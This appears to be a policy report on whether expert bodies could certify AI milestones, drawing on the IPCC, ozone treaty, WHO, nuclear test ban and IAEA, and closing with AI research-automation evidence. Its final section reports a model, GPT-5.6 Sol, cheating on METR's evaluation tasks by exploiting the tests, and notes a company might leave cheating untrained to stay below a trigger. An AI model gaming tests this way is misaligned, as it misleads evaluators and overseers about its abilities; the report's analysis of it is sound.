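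The stocktake is the closest that assessment comes to a decision in the climate regime. But it only informs the parties, and each one still sets its own national target. A government can set a target far below 60% without breaking any rule of the stocktake.

Outside the treaties, the 2018 report had quicker effects. Within a week of its release, the British government asked its climate advisers whether the country should change its long-term emissions target, and in June 2019 Parliament made net zero by 2050 law. The timing of that change is hard to explain without the report.

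### Where the IPCC's work gained legal force

The IPCC's most binding output is the set of manuals that countries use to estimate their emissions, written by its task force on national inventories. In the simplest method, a country multiplies the amount of an activity by an emission factor. If its power stations burn 10 million tonnes of bituminous coal, and the manual's default factors give 2.44 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne of that coal, it reports 24.4 million tonnes of carbon dioxide. The Kyoto Protocol required methods that the IPCC had accepted and the parties had agreed on, and the Paris rules use similar wording.

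An IPCC manual gains legal force when the treaty parties adopt a particular edition, not when the panel accepts it. Under Kyoto, each country calculated its own emissions, and expert review teams checked the results. A separate compliance committee judged whether countries had met the requirements. In April 2008 that committee found that Greece's system for estimating its emissions was inadequate and suspended the country from emissions trading until November. The requirements relied on the IPCC's work, but the panel itself did not have to assess Greece.

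The parties also borrowed the IPCC's exchange rates between gases, called global warming potentials. These express how much a tonne of another gas warms the planet over a century compared with a tonne of carbon dioxide. The IPCC's value for methane was 21 in 1995, 25 in 2007 and 28 in 2013. A country that emits 100 million tonnes of carbon dioxide and 2 million tonnes of methane therefore has a total of

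100 + (2 × 21) = 142 million tonnes with the 1995 value,

100 + (2 × 25) = 150 million with the 2007 value, and 156 million with the 2013 value.

If the country's allowance were 145 million tonnes, it would meet its commitment under the oldest version of the science and break it under either later version, even though it had emitted the same amount of each gas.

Kyoto's drafters expected the IPCC to revise its global warming potentials, so they fixed the 1995 values for the first commitment period and provided that any revision would apply only to later commitments. The countries knowingly used outdated figures for years because they needed a stable rule more than the latest science. Drafters of an AI trigger would face the same choice, but a fixed test would go out of date much sooner.

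Courts have also given force to the IPCC's findings. In December 2019 the Dutch Supreme Court upheld an order that the Netherlands cut emissions by at least 25% from 1990 levels by the end of 2020. The judges relied on a range of 25–40% for industrialised countries from the IPCC's 2007 assessment. That range appeared in a technical chapter, which governments had accepted as a whole, not in the summary they had approved line by line.

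The most important ruling came on 23 July 2025, when the International Court of Justice gave its advisory opinion on states' climate obligations. The judges had met a group of IPCC authors before the hearings, and the court relied mainly on the panel's reports for the science, noting that participating states generally regarded them as the best available science. The court also concluded that 1.5 °C had become the parties' agreed primary temperature goal under the Paris Agreement, although the treaty's text puts "well below" 2 °C first.

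The court based that conclusion largely on the decisions that the parties had taken in Glasgow and Dubai, which had relied on the IPCC. A figure that several governments would not welcome in 2018 thus helped to shape the court's reading of their legal duties seven years later. The opinion isn't binding, but national courts and future negotiators can cite it. Seven years is a very long time for a finding about AI, though, and the figure's influence on the court depended on two political agreements that nobody could have promised in advance.

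### The danger that nobody defined

The Convention's objective is to stabilise greenhouse gases at a level that would prevent "dangerous anthropogenic [human-caused] interference with the climate system". This is the treaty's most important threshold, and the drafters did not define it. The IPCC would have been the obvious body to do so if they had wanted scientists to define it.

The IPCC never decided what level of climate change counts as dangerous. In its 2001 assessment, it explained that science can supply evidence about what is dangerous, but that the decision is a value judgement for societies and governments. The assessment instead included a diagram showing how several kinds of risk, such as extreme weather and damage to unique ecosystems, grow as the planet warms. The colours shaded gradually from white to red, with no line marking where danger begins.

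EU ministers adopted 2 °C as a limit on warming in 1996. Other governments accepted it in Copenhagen and Cancún more than a decade later, and then reopened the question for the island states. People who would lose their country to the sea at 2 °C had reason to want a lower limit than people who would not, and no amount of evidence about sea level would have settled that difference.

This caution probably helped the IPCC survive. If it had announced in 1995 that 2 °C was dangerous, states that disliked the conclusion could have objected in the approval session, correctly, that it went beyond science. But for eighteen years after 1992, the parties' objective had no agreed number. An AI treaty with a clause about "dangerous capabilities" would put the UN Panel in the same position.

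### The 1.5 °C threshold, worked through

Once the Paris Agreement had named 1.5 °C, the remaining question was whether the world had warmed by that much. This should be easier to certify than an AI capability threshold, because thermometers measure temperature far better than any test measures AI's ability to do research.

The parties left out three things that a certifier would need: which years count as "pre-industrial", over how long a period to average the temperature, and who should announce the result. The IPCC uses the average of 1850–1900 as its pre-industrial baseline, though thermometers then covered only part of the globe. It has used two averaging periods. In 2018 it measured warming over 30 years centred on a given year, extending the current trend where the period ran into the future. In 2021 it used 20-year periods and dated a crossing to the middle of the first one whose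 average passes the limit. Nobody has settled who should announce the result.

The averaging is necessary because temperatures vary from year to year; 2025, for example, was slightly cooler than 2024. In January 2025 the World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the UN's weather and climate agency, combined six datasets and put 2024 at 1.55 °C above the 1850–1900 average, plus or minus 0.13 °C. It said 2024 was likely the first calendar year above 1.5 °C. If the ±0.13 °C is a 95% range, the chance that 2024 exceeded 1.5 °C was about 77%, which fits the word "likely". The WMO stressed that one year above 1.5 °C does not mean the world has missed the Paris goal, which concerns warming over decades. In March 2025 it estimated long-term warming at between 1.34 and 1.41 °C.

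A 20-year average solves the problem of noise and creates one of delay. Suppose that the underlying trend crosses 1.5 °C in the middle of 2030. The 20 years centred on that date run from mid-2020 to mid-2040, so nobody can complete the average until 2040. If the planet warms by about 0.25 °C a decade, the trend will by then have reached

1.5 + (0.025 × 10) = 1.75 °C.

The certificate would be correct, and the world would be halfway from the limit it describes to 2 °C.

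A shorter average gives an earlier but less reliable answer. If individual years scatter independently around the trend by about 0.1 °C, the typical error of an *n*-year average is 0.1/√*n* °C. Dividing that by the yearly warming of 0.025 °C gives the error in the crossing date, in years.

| Years averaged | Delay before the average is complete | Typical error in temperature | Typical error in the date |
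|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Half a year | 0.10 °C | 4 years |
| 5 | 2.5 years | 0.045 °C | 2 years |
| 20 | 10 years | 0.022 °C | 1 year |

The real errors are larger. El Niño, the warm Pacific phase, can raise temperatures in two successive years, so the years aren't fully independent. The 1850–1900 baseline is also uncertain, and a 0.1 °C error in it would move the date by four years whatever the length of the average. Still, the table suggests that a five-year average would be a reasonable choice for a treaty that attached duties to the crossing, since it would shorten the wait by seven and a half years and add one year of error.

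Scientists have proposed ways to avoid the delay. In 2023 Richard Betts, of Britain's weather service, and colleagues suggested combining the last ten years of observations with a forecast for the next ten, which would give a 20-year average centred on the present. In 2025 Emanuele Bevacqua and colleagues argued that the first single year above 1.5 °C probably already falls within the 20-year period that will eventually count as the crossing. Both approaches seem scientifically sound, but they replace a measurement with an inference about the future, which a government facing costly duties would contest.

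The Paris Agreement places no new duties on governments when warming crosses 1.5°C, which may be why there has been little fight over who should declare the crossing. The WMO can say plainly that a single year was above 1.5°C, and caution that the limit refers to warming over decades, without costing any country money.

An AI milestone would be noisier than a temperature limit in some ways, because test results vary with the tasks and with how testers set up the model. But AI abilities, unlike temperatures, rarely fall back after rising, so a certifier wouldn't have to wait decades for confirmation. Drafters could write the measure, the averaging period and the name of the certifier into the text, which the Paris parties didn't do. They would then have to decide how much delay to accept. At the pace the UN Panel cites for software tasks, the length of tasks AI can complete would roughly double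 or triple during even a six-month check.

### The fight over the calendar

The IPCC is in the worst crisis of its history, with governments arguing over when its next reports should appear rather than over any finding. The second global stocktake ends at a climate conference in late 2028. One group of countries wants all three main volumes of the seventh assessment out by then, and another wants one or two of them to follow in 2029.

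Six IPCC plenary meetings in a row since 2024 failed to agree on a timetable. At the sixth, in Addis Ababa in October 2026, the panel's chair, Jim Skea, suspended the talks with no agreed timetable or budget, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* on the meeting (2026). One of the panel's scientific co-chairs told Reuters that schedules normally take "a matter of minutes" to approve.

Down To Earth's *IPCC fails to agree on climate science report timeline for sixth time* (2026) reported that India, Saudi Arabia, Russia, Iran and several others favour 2029 for the volumes on climate impacts and on cutting emissions. They argue that a rushed schedule would overload reviewers and shut out scientists from poorer countries, who have less time and money for unpaid work. Kenya's representative, the climate scientist Joyce Kimutai, made the same point to Reuters. The group of least developed countries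 disagrees, and its chair called the delay a betrayal of vulnerable countries that urgently need climate action. Others suspect that oil producers want the delay to avoid pressure to cut emissions. Russia's economy ministry called this a deliberate misrepresentation.

The case for more time has some merit. *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* (Bomzan, 2026) lists the four schedules under consideration after Addis Ababa. The two fastest would finish in September or October 2028, and the slowest in July 2029. The technical phase of the stocktake, when experts work through the evidence, ends in June 2028. Even on the fastest schedules, only the physical science volume would be ready by then, and the other two would reach the ministers without having gone through that phase.

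A resumed online session agreed on a 2027 budget on 4 December and deferred talks on the timetable to a March meeting in Singapore, according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026). Skea had warned that reports could be ready by the end of 2028 only if governments decided before the end of 2026. The IPCC announced that its work could continue. Robert Vautard, a co-chair of the physical science group, said this was true, but under very difficult conditions, and called the announcement "optimistic", even "misleading".

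The episode matters for any plan to give a panel like this a certifying role. A government that feared a finding could delay it by asking for more time, a wider range of authors and another round of review. These are reasonable requests, and easier to make in public than a challenge to the science. Under a consensus rule, the government could keep making them. The UN Panel's annual deadline protects it from such delay better than the IPCC's rules do, although the General Assembly could change the deadline.

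### The American exit

A presidential memorandum of 7 January 2026 listed the IPCC and the Convention among 66 international bodies and treaties that the United States would leave. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* on the US exit (2026) explains that there is no formal way to withdraw from the IPCC, because any member of the UN or the WMO may take part. A government can only stop attending and stop paying. The United States had already done both. It missed a plenary for the first time in March 2025 and paid nothing that year.

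The United States has been the IPCC's largest donor, giving about $67 million over the panel's history. That is roughly 30% of all voluntary contributions and more than four times as much as the next-largest donor, the EU. American scientists have been harder to withdraw than American funding. Fifty-five of the seventh assessment's authors work at American institutions, and universities and philanthropists are helping to pay for their travel.

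The United States has given the required year's notice that it is leaving the UN climate convention. The withdrawal takes effect on 27 February 2027, according to OKDiario's *EEUU dejará la Convención Climática de la ONU en febrero de 2027*. The United States will then be the only country outside the treaty. Thirty-four years of approved IPCC summaries did not prevent this. When the administration came to see climate policy itself as a bad bargain, it left the forum where the findings mattered and did not need to refute them. A government that disliked an AI certifier's first finding could do the same.

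### Did the science cause the treaties?

Scholars disagree about how much of this history the IPCC caused. The older and simpler view, which the IPCC's leaders have often encouraged, is that scientists establish the facts and governments then act on them. In 2009 the IPCC's chair, Rajendra Pachauri, told heads of state that their governments had approved the latest report and therefore had "full ownership of its contents". The political scientist Peter Haas argued more cautiously that expert communities do change policy, but mainly when they develop their knowledge outside governments' control. On his account the IPCC is a weak example of how science can change policy, because governments designed and supervise it.

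Other researchers think that politics influences climate science at least as often as the reverse. Shardul Agrawala's history of the IPCC's origins describes how the US government pressed for an intergovernmental body in the 1980s, partly because officials distrusted an existing group of independent scientists. Jasmine Livingston and Markku Rummukainen showed that the Paris goal of 1.5 °C surprised many climate researchers, who had to reorganise their work to answer a question diplomats had asked. Rolf Lidskog and Göran Sundqvist argue more broadly that scientific consensus doesn't produce agreements by itself, and science gains influence once politics has made it relevant.

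The order of events gives some support to the second group. The parties decided in Berlin to strengthen their commitments before the 1995 assessment appeared, and they chose 1.5 °C three years before the IPCC reported on it. The rise in emissions also counts against the view that facts lead to action. The world's fossil carbon dioxide emissions were more than 60% higher in 2024 than in 1990, the year of the first report. Perhaps they would have risen even further without the IPCC, but there is no way to test that.

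Governments had begun to prepare for a climate convention before the IPCC's 1990 report, but they opened formal negotiations only after it. The figures in the 2018 special report also came before the political texts that used them. The treaties depended most clearly on the IPCC's inventory rules, because without them no government could have checked another's promise, and no one else was ready to write them for every country.

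So the IPCC seems to have had little power over whether governments would accept costly limits, but considerable power over which numbers they used when they wanted an agreement and what they could later deny without embarrassment. De Pryck is somewhat sceptical even of this, because line-by-line approval tends to remove politically sensitive material. Governments can end up with a text that they all endorse but that avoids the questions they most need to settle. Some researchers have therefore suggested sending the most contested questions to processes independent of the IPCC and of governments, which is roughly the division of labour that advocates of a separate AI certifier want.

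## Expert bodies whose findings carry legal consequences

The IPCC's figures gained legal force only after governments or courts adopted them. Some treaties connect technical findings to official action more closely. The most useful comparisons are the regimes for the ozone layer, disease outbreaks, nuclear tests and nuclear material. In all of them, someone other than the experts takes the last step, but the rules for that step and the time it takes differ.

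### The ozone treaty

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits the production and use of chemicals that damage the ozone layer. At least every four years, its parties must review those limits with the help of panels of scientists, engineers and economists. Under the text of the *Montreal Protocol*, they can then use an "adjustment", which no parliament has to ratify, to tighten the limits on chemicals already listed. The secretariat circulates any proposal at least six months before the meeting where it will be considered. If the parties can't reach consensus, a two-thirds majority can decide, provided it includes most of the developed and most of the developing countries voting. A rule quoted in *Adjustments to Annex E of The Montreal Protocol* makes the decision binding on every party, including those that voted against it, normally six months after the treaty's depositary sends it out.

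In 2007 the parties used this power on hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), gases used in air conditioners and insulating foam. Production was rising in developing countries, and IISD (2008), a sustainable development institute, linked the rise to a perverse incentive under the Kyoto Protocol. Factories that made one common HCFC also produced a powerful greenhouse gas as waste and could earn carbon credits by destroying it, so making more of the HCFC brought in extra money.

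The parties asked their technical panel to study the problem in November 2006. Governments had until mid-March 2007 to propose faster schedules, and in September the parties agreed on one in Montreal. They said they were acting "on the basis of assessments", according to UNEP's *Annex III* (2007), but they chose the schedule themselves. It became binding on 14 May 2008, less than eight months after the meeting and about eighteen months after they had asked for the study, which is quick for a treaty.

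The first new limit on developing countries came later still. They had to freeze their HCFC use from 1 January 2013, as UNEP's *Decision XX/9* notes, instead of from 2016. *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol with regard to Annex C, Group I* set the cap at the average of 2009 and 2010, whereas the old rules would have used the 2015 level. If a country's use was growing by 10% a year, the old cap would have been

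1.1⁶ / 1.05 ≈ 1.69

times as high as the new one. But 2009 and 2010 were still in the future when the parties chose them, so a country could raise its allowance by using more in those two years. Drafters of an AI agreement would create the same incentive if they tied a laboratory's limits to its future activity.

Each government measures and reports its own consumption, which is production plus imports minus exports, with each gas weighted by how much ozone it destroys. The parties can also revise the weights by adjustment. The weights give everyone a common unit, but the system relies on honest reports. By 2010 governments were supposed to have ended almost all production of CFC-11, an older and more harmful gas. In 2018 the American atmospheric scientist Stephen Montzka and colleagues found that CFC-11 emissions had risen by about a quarter since 2012. Other researchers used data from stations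 in South Korea and Japan to trace much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell again after Chinese authorities acted against illegal producers.

Scientists discovered this breach because gas from a hidden factory ends up in air that anyone can sample, but it still took them several years. An AI laboratory that automates its research releases nothing comparable, though its electricity use might give some hint of what it is doing.

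The power to adjust also covers only listed chemicals. To limit another family of gases, the parties had to negotiate the Kigali Amendment of 2016, which each state then had to ratify. The United States did so only in 2022. An AI agreement with the same rules could let a majority lower an existing threshold, but adding a threshold for a new kind of dangerous ability would require a new negotiation.

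### Declaring a health emergency

Under the International Health Regulations, which bind nearly every state, governments must notify the World Health Organization (WHO) within 24 hours of assessing an event as a possible international emergency. A committee of outside experts then advises WHO's Director-General, "who makes the final decision" on whether it is one, according to WHO's *Statement on the second meeting* (2020). The regulations define an emergency as an extraordinary event that puts other states at risk through the international spread of disease and may require a coordinated response, but they set no threshold for the number of cases or deaths.

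The committee first met about the new coronavirus on 22 January 2020 and disagreed over whether it met this definition. The next day WHO recorded "divergent views" and 557 confirmed cases in China. The members were still split when they met again, so the Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, declined to declare an emergency, according to Healio's *WHO* (2020). A week later, WHO (2020) reported 7,711 confirmed cases in China, about 14 times as many, though laboratories were also testing more people. It also reported 83 cases in 18 other countries, and the virus had spread between people in three of them. On 30 January the committee agreed that the outbreak met the criteria, and Tedros declared an emergency that day.

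The eight-day delay had several causes. The criteria were vague, the committee could only answer yes or no, and WHO had no right to inspect, so it depended on governments for information. That dependence may also explain the tone of the committee's advice, reproduced by the UN's population agency (UNFPA, 2020), that people should see the declaration "in the spirit of support and appreciation for China". A certifier that needed a government's permission to enter AI laboratories would be tempted to write about that government in the same way.

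In 2021 an independent panel set up at the request of WHO's member states concluded that the COVID-19 outbreak had probably met the criteria for an international emergency by 22 January 2020. It was more troubled by what happened after the declaration, when many governments waited through February before acting. A declaration allows WHO to issue temporary recommendations, but governments can ignore them. In 2020 many promptly restricted travel from China, although WHO's emergency committee had not recommended it.

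The International Health Regulations give emergency committees only an advisory role, so the WHO Director-General can at least reach a decision when committee members disagree. In July 2022, nine members of the mpox committee opposed declaring an emergency and six supported it. Director-General Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus declared one anyway and explained why.

WHO's members amended the regulations in 2024, and the changes took effect in September 2025 for states that had not rejected them. The United States rejected them in July. The Director-General must now also decide whether an emergency caused by an infectious disease is a "pandemic emergency". To qualify, the disease must be doing three things, or be at high risk of doing them: spreading widely within several countries, overwhelming health systems, and causing substantial social or economic disruption. It must also need a faster and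 broader international response. This second level of warning partly answers the complaint about a yes or no choice. However, the definition contains no numerical thresholds, and the duties to help other states depend on national law and available resources.

In 2017 the World Bank sold bonds that would release money to poor countries when an outbreak met fixed numerical conditions, which a calculation agent checked using WHO data. The bonds released about $196 million for the coronavirus in April 2020, after a built-in wait of twelve weeks. They released nothing for the Ebola outbreak in eastern Congo between 2018 and 2020, which killed more than 2,200 people, because the terms required at least 20 deaths in a second country. Crop insurers face the same basis risk, which is the chance that a payout based on fixed conditions won't match the actual losses.

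### Judging a nuclear test

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 separates measurement from judgement more strictly than the health regulations do. Its monitoring organisation, the CTBTO, runs a worldwide network of instruments that detect shock waves and airborne radioactive particles and gases. It has had a multinational technical staff in Vienna since 1997, according to CTBTO's *Annual Report 2017* (2018). The staff analyse the signals and send the results to all member states. The decision on whether an event was a nuclear explosion "lies with the Member States" (CTBTO (2016)).

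At 03:30 UTC on 3 September 2017, the network detected a large shock at North Korea's test site. More than 100 stations contributed to the analysis. The organisation's head, Lassina Zerbo, announced an "unusual seismic event" that day and said only what it would mean if confirmed as a nuclear test (CTBTO, 2017). According to Defense One's *North Korea Is Testing Not Just Bombs* (2017), locating a magnitude 6.1 event was easy, but confirming that it was nuclear was harder, because the clearest evidence is short-lived radioactive gas that may or may not leak from the site. North Korea announced the same day that it had tested a hydrogen bomb, and the Security Council tightened its sanctions eight days later.

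The Security Council has tended to act before xenon from a nuclear test is detected. It imposed sanctions on North Korea five days after the country's first test, on 9 October 2006. The CTBTO's station in Yellowknife, Canada, detected traces of xenon about two weeks after the test, which confirmed that it was nuclear (CTBTO). After the 2013 test, the Council acted within 23 days, while xenon was detected only after around 55. Nobody had to wait for certification, since North Korea had announced each test itself.

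A test that the responsible government denied would be harder to judge. In August 1997 instruments recorded a small shock near Russia's Novaya Zemlya test site in the Arctic, and some American officials suspected a nuclear explosion. Independent seismologists used open data to place it under the sea, about 130 kilometres from the site. Later that year a panel of outside experts advising the CIA agreed that it was not a nuclear test. Without shared data, the American suspicion might have persisted. The case supports leaving the judgement to states if they all see the same measurements, and the public repository of AI test results promised in Paris could work similarly. But the repository would contain only what companies and evaluators chose to submit, whereas the CTBTO runs its own stations.

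The treaty would also let inspectors visit a suspected test site, but it cannot enter into force until 44 named states ratify it. Several, including the United States and China, have not. The network has therefore operated for years without the inspections that were supposed to settle disputed cases. Negotiators of an AI agreement could avoid this delay by letting access rights take effect among the states that have joined, though those might not include the states with the leading laboratories.

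### Inspections in Iran

The IAEA comes closest to the separate certifier that some people want for AI. Non-Proliferation Treaty members that have no nuclear weapons must declare their nuclear material and let the agency's inspectors check it, which usually works. The agency's head, Rafael Grossi, said inspectors visited more than 1,400 facilities and other locations last year and reached conclusions about 179 states (News, *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant IAEA access*, 2026).

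If inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) find that a state has broken its obligations, they report it to the director general, who reports it to the 35-country Board of Governors. If the Board agrees, it must report the case to the agency's members, the UN Security Council and the UN General Assembly. Arms Control Association's *IAEA Noncompliance Reporting and the Iran Case* describes this process as clear and automatic in theory. The Vienna research centre VCDNP (2022) counted only six cases of non-compliance up to that year.

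Iran's case began with uranium traces at sites it had never declared as nuclear. Inspectors had sought an explanation since 2019, and the IAEA's Board passed five resolutions on this between 2020 and 2024. On 12 June 2025, six years after the first questions, the Board found Iran in non-compliance by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions (Murphy, 2025, *IAEA Board Declares Iran in Breach of Non-Proliferation Obligations*). Russia, China and Burkina Faso voted against. The director general's report had described missing material and Iran's failure to give credible answers, and the Board drew the legal conclusion. Iran called the resolution political and objected that none of the agency's reports had mentioned non-compliance, according to Iran International.

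The Board also relied on Article 19 of Iran's safeguards agreement, which applies when the agency is "not able to verify" that no material has been diverted to weapons (IAEA, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran*, 2025). Under this rule, a state can be referred to the Security Council just for keeping inspectors from checking, without proof that it is building a bomb. This is a partial precedent for presuming that an AI laboratory has reached the capability threshold if it won't open its records.

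The Board deferred reporting Iran to the Security Council that day, without setting a date. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States soon joined. By the end of June the IAEA had withdrawn all its inspectors for safety reasons. Iran then refused to let them back into the damaged sites, and its ambassador later argued that safe access was "materially impossible". The Board deferred its report again in September and November 2025 and in March 2026, although the agency's statute required it to report, as the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026) sets out. In June 2026 the Board expressed regret that Iran had not complied, but again sent no report (IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026)).

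The IAEA Board of Governors voted on 9 September 2026 to report Iran to the Security Council, by 23 votes to 3 with 8 abstentions, almost fifteen months after finding it in non-compliance. In the previous case, the Board found Iran in non-compliance in September 2005 and reported it in February 2006. The Security Council imposed sanctions in December 2006, fifteen months after the finding.

Governments wanted the deferrals to leave room for diplomacy, which a Board of government representatives is good at weighing. But the Board was also the certifying body, so it was making a political judgement about when its own finding should count, and the statute set no deadline to prevent this.

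The report has had little effect so far. On 17 September Russia and China vetoed an extension of the mandate of the experts who monitor sanctions on Iran, although 11 of the Council's 15 members supported it (Anadolu, *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session*, 2026). Both countries had also opposed the Board's resolution, and the Arms Control Association thought Council action unlikely for that reason (*IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council*, 2026). In mid-November the agency still could not rule out that Iran had diverted declared material (Hürriyet Daily News, *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*, 2026). The missing stock included about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, which contains 264 kilograms of the fissile isotope. The IAEA treats about 25 kilograms of that isotope as enough for one bomb, so Iran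 may have had enough for about ten if it enriched the uranium further. On 19 November inspectors still had no access to the bombed sites (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*, 2026).

The Security Council resolution that endorsed the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran suspended earlier sanctions but let any participant in the deal complain of serious violations. Thirty days after a complaint, the sanctions would return unless the Council voted to keep them suspended. A permanent member could therefore veto continued relief but not the return of sanctions. Britain, France and Germany complained on 28 August 2025, citing an enriched uranium stockpile that inspectors had put at more than 40 times the agreed limit. The sanctions returned a month later.

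This is probably the best evidence here that states can agree in advance on a trigger with serious consequences, but it doesn't show that they can agree on whether a state has used it properly. The resolution required only that the complaining state believe there was a serious violation. Russia and China still say that the sanctions never legally returned, and Russia repeated that argument when it vetoed the experts' mandate.

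### What makes a finding bind

Five features seem to matter most: a measurable quantity agreed in advance, a right of access, a named decision-maker, a deadline, and a consequence agreed before anyone knows whom it will hurt. None of the four regimes has all five in full.

A measurable quantity leaves people less to dispute. Parties to the Montreal Protocol argue over schedules and money, but rarely over how to count a tonne of HCFC. The terms "extraordinary event" and "non-compliance" leave more to judgement, and the experts or governments applying them have disagreed. The threshold "AI systems do most of the research" would similarly depend on judgement until the parties choose a way to measure it. The Ebola outbreak shows the risk of choosing a measure carelessly.

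A legal duty to grant access matters more because it makes refusal a violation than because it guarantees entry. Iran kept inspectors out of the bombed sites despite such a duty, but its refusal became part of the case against it. A company that ignores the two AI panels breaks no rule, so readers can infer little from its silence.

A named decision-maker needs a way to decide when people disagree. Tedros could overrule a committee, and the IAEA's Board could act with 19 votes out of 35. The UN Panel has no comparable rule, and the Safety Report's chair has the final say only over the report's text.

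Deadlines and agreed consequences work best together. The 30-day deadline on the Iran sanctions forced a result because the resolution specified what would happen when it passed. WHO made its declaration fairly quickly in 2020, but governments had promised little action in response. The AI panels have publication dates, but no agreed consequence follows from what they publish.

| Feature | Ozone treaty | WHO | Test ban | IAEA | UN Panel | Safety Report |
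|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measurable quantity | Weighted tonnes of each gas | No, broad criteria | Partly, signals measured but their cause judged | Partly, material measured but compliance judged | None | None |
| Right of access | Mainly national reports, though anyone can sample the air | Duty to notify, no right to inspect | Own sensors, inspections only once in force | Yes, though a state can refuse in practice | None | None |
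| Decision-maker | Meeting of the parties | Director-General | Each member state | Board, then Security Council | None | None, though the chair controls the text |
| Deadline | Normally six months from notice to binding duty | For national reports, none for a declaration | For sending data, none for a judgement | None for the Board's report | For annual reports only | Publication before summits only |
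| Agreed consequence | Binding limits | Non-binding recommendations | Sanctions possible but not automatic | Mandatory report to the Council, further action optional | None | None |

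## Whether the panels could establish a milestone, and in time

If the parties to an agreement asked the UN Panel this month whether AI systems do most of the AI research at any laboratory, the Panel would begin with what others have published. It runs no tests and has no right to anyone's records. The main evidence comes from Anthropic, which estimates how much of its own research its AI leads; OpenAI, which claims to have built an automated research intern; and METR, a non-profit that tests what AI agents can do.

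### What a certifier could look at today

Anthropic's figure comes closest to the wording of the clause. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, the company estimated that its model Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development as of August, up from less than 1% in February. Humans still supervise the work that Claude leads. Anthropic acknowledged that it used its own models to make the ratings.

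Anthropic is about halfway to "most" on that figure. But *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that Claude wrote over 80% of the code Anthropic merged in May, so on that measure the company reached "most" months ago. Both figures could be accurate, since writing code is only part of research.

Anthropic holds the records behind both numbers, and errors in the ratings could matter a lot. If the model raters credited Claude with a tenth of the work that people led, and people with a tenth of the work that Claude led, the index would be 0.1 + 0.8*s*, where *s* is the true share of work that Claude led. A reading of 26% would then mean a true share of 20%. If the raters instead credited Claude with a fifth of the work that people led and made no mistakes the other way, the same reading would mean a true share of 7.5%. An outsider who could check a few hundred of the rated records by hand could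 soon estimate the size of these errors.

On 6 September, in *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI announced that by its own measurements it had an "automated research intern", a system that, under human direction, does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had named September 2026 as the target almost a year earlier, so the company had some reason to conclude that it had arrived on time. OpenAI added that people still set its research priorities. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), people had to intervene in more than half of the agents' successful tasks lasting four to eight hours.

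The company wrote the definition, took the measurements and announced the result, so it did a certifier's whole job by itself. Its milestone also wouldn't show whether the example clause's condition had been met, because it describes what a system can do when given a task, and the clause depends on how much of a laboratory's work AI actually does.

METR's figures come from outside the companies. Its best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. The length is the time a skilled person would need, so a horizon of ten hours doesn't mean that the model runs for ten hours, as eWEEK's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains. METR gives AI agents software tasks of many lengths, records which ones they complete and fits a curve to the results, roughly

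success rate = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*),

where *t* is the human time for a task, *h* is the 50% horizon and *k* describes how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. The length at which the model succeeds 80% of the time is *h*/4^(1/*k*). If *k* is 0.6, that is a tenth of *h*.

A clause that named a time horizon without a success rate would be almost meaningless. The 2026 Safety Report said that AI agents could reliably complete some software tasks that take a programmer about half an hour, counting 80% success as reliable. METR's table from the previous month gave Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 320 minutes at 50% success. A two-hour threshold would fall between those figures.

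METR also depends on the companies for access. It disclosed that it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max under a non-disclosure agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve what it published. METR had earlier found that further incremental development of OpenAI's GPT-5 models was unlikely to pose risks through automating AI research, and it judged the new model a low-risk step along the same path. This is close to certifying that the threshold in the running example had not been crossed. METR had far more access than either panel has, and OpenAI could still have withheld its approval.

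The measurement was imprecise even in this ordinary case. METR estimated the model's 50% time horizon at 162 minutes, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes. The top of that range is 4.7 times the bottom, a gap equal to about nine months of progress if horizons double every four months.

### One model, three time horizons

The range became far wider in June 2026, when METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release. R&D World reported that METR detected cheating more often than in any public model it had evaluated. Cheating here means passing a task by exploiting the test instead of doing the work. The effect of cheating on the result depends on how the scorer counts it.

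METR (2026) published three estimates of Sol's 50% horizon. The last column below compares them with a hypothetical trigger of 40 hours, a working week. It treats METR's 95% intervals as rough probability ranges, assuming a bell curve on a logarithmic scale.

| How the scorer counts cheating | Estimated horizon | 95% interval | Chance that the horizon exceeds 40 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| As failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | About 2.5% |
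| Not at all (attempts discarded) | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | About 75% |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range of the tests | High, but not measurable |

In the earlier example, one Panel member would certify above 10% and the other only above 50%. They would agree about Sol under every row of the table. Their answer would change only with the scoring rule, so the rule matters more here than how cautious the members are.

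METR doesn't consider any of the three numbers robust. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* compares the result to a bathroom scale that reads 130 pounds when someone is barefoot and more than 3,000 pounds when they wear boots. After METR discarded the attempts in which Sol cheated, it had no data on several of its longest and most informative tasks, apparently because Sol cheated every time it tried them. METR turned to the long-term trend and to other test scores, supplied by OpenAI, for a wider view of the model's abilities.

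Each scoring rule is defensible. Someone who fears AI that speeds up research should count cheating as failure, because faked results don't advance a research project. But a model that cheated might have been able to do the work honestly, so this rule probably understates what it can do. Someone who fears AI that evades restrictions might reasonably treat a clever cheat as a worrying success.

Counting cheating as failure would also give a company that wanted to stay below a trigger less reason to train the cheating out, because a model that cheats a lot gets a shorter horizon.

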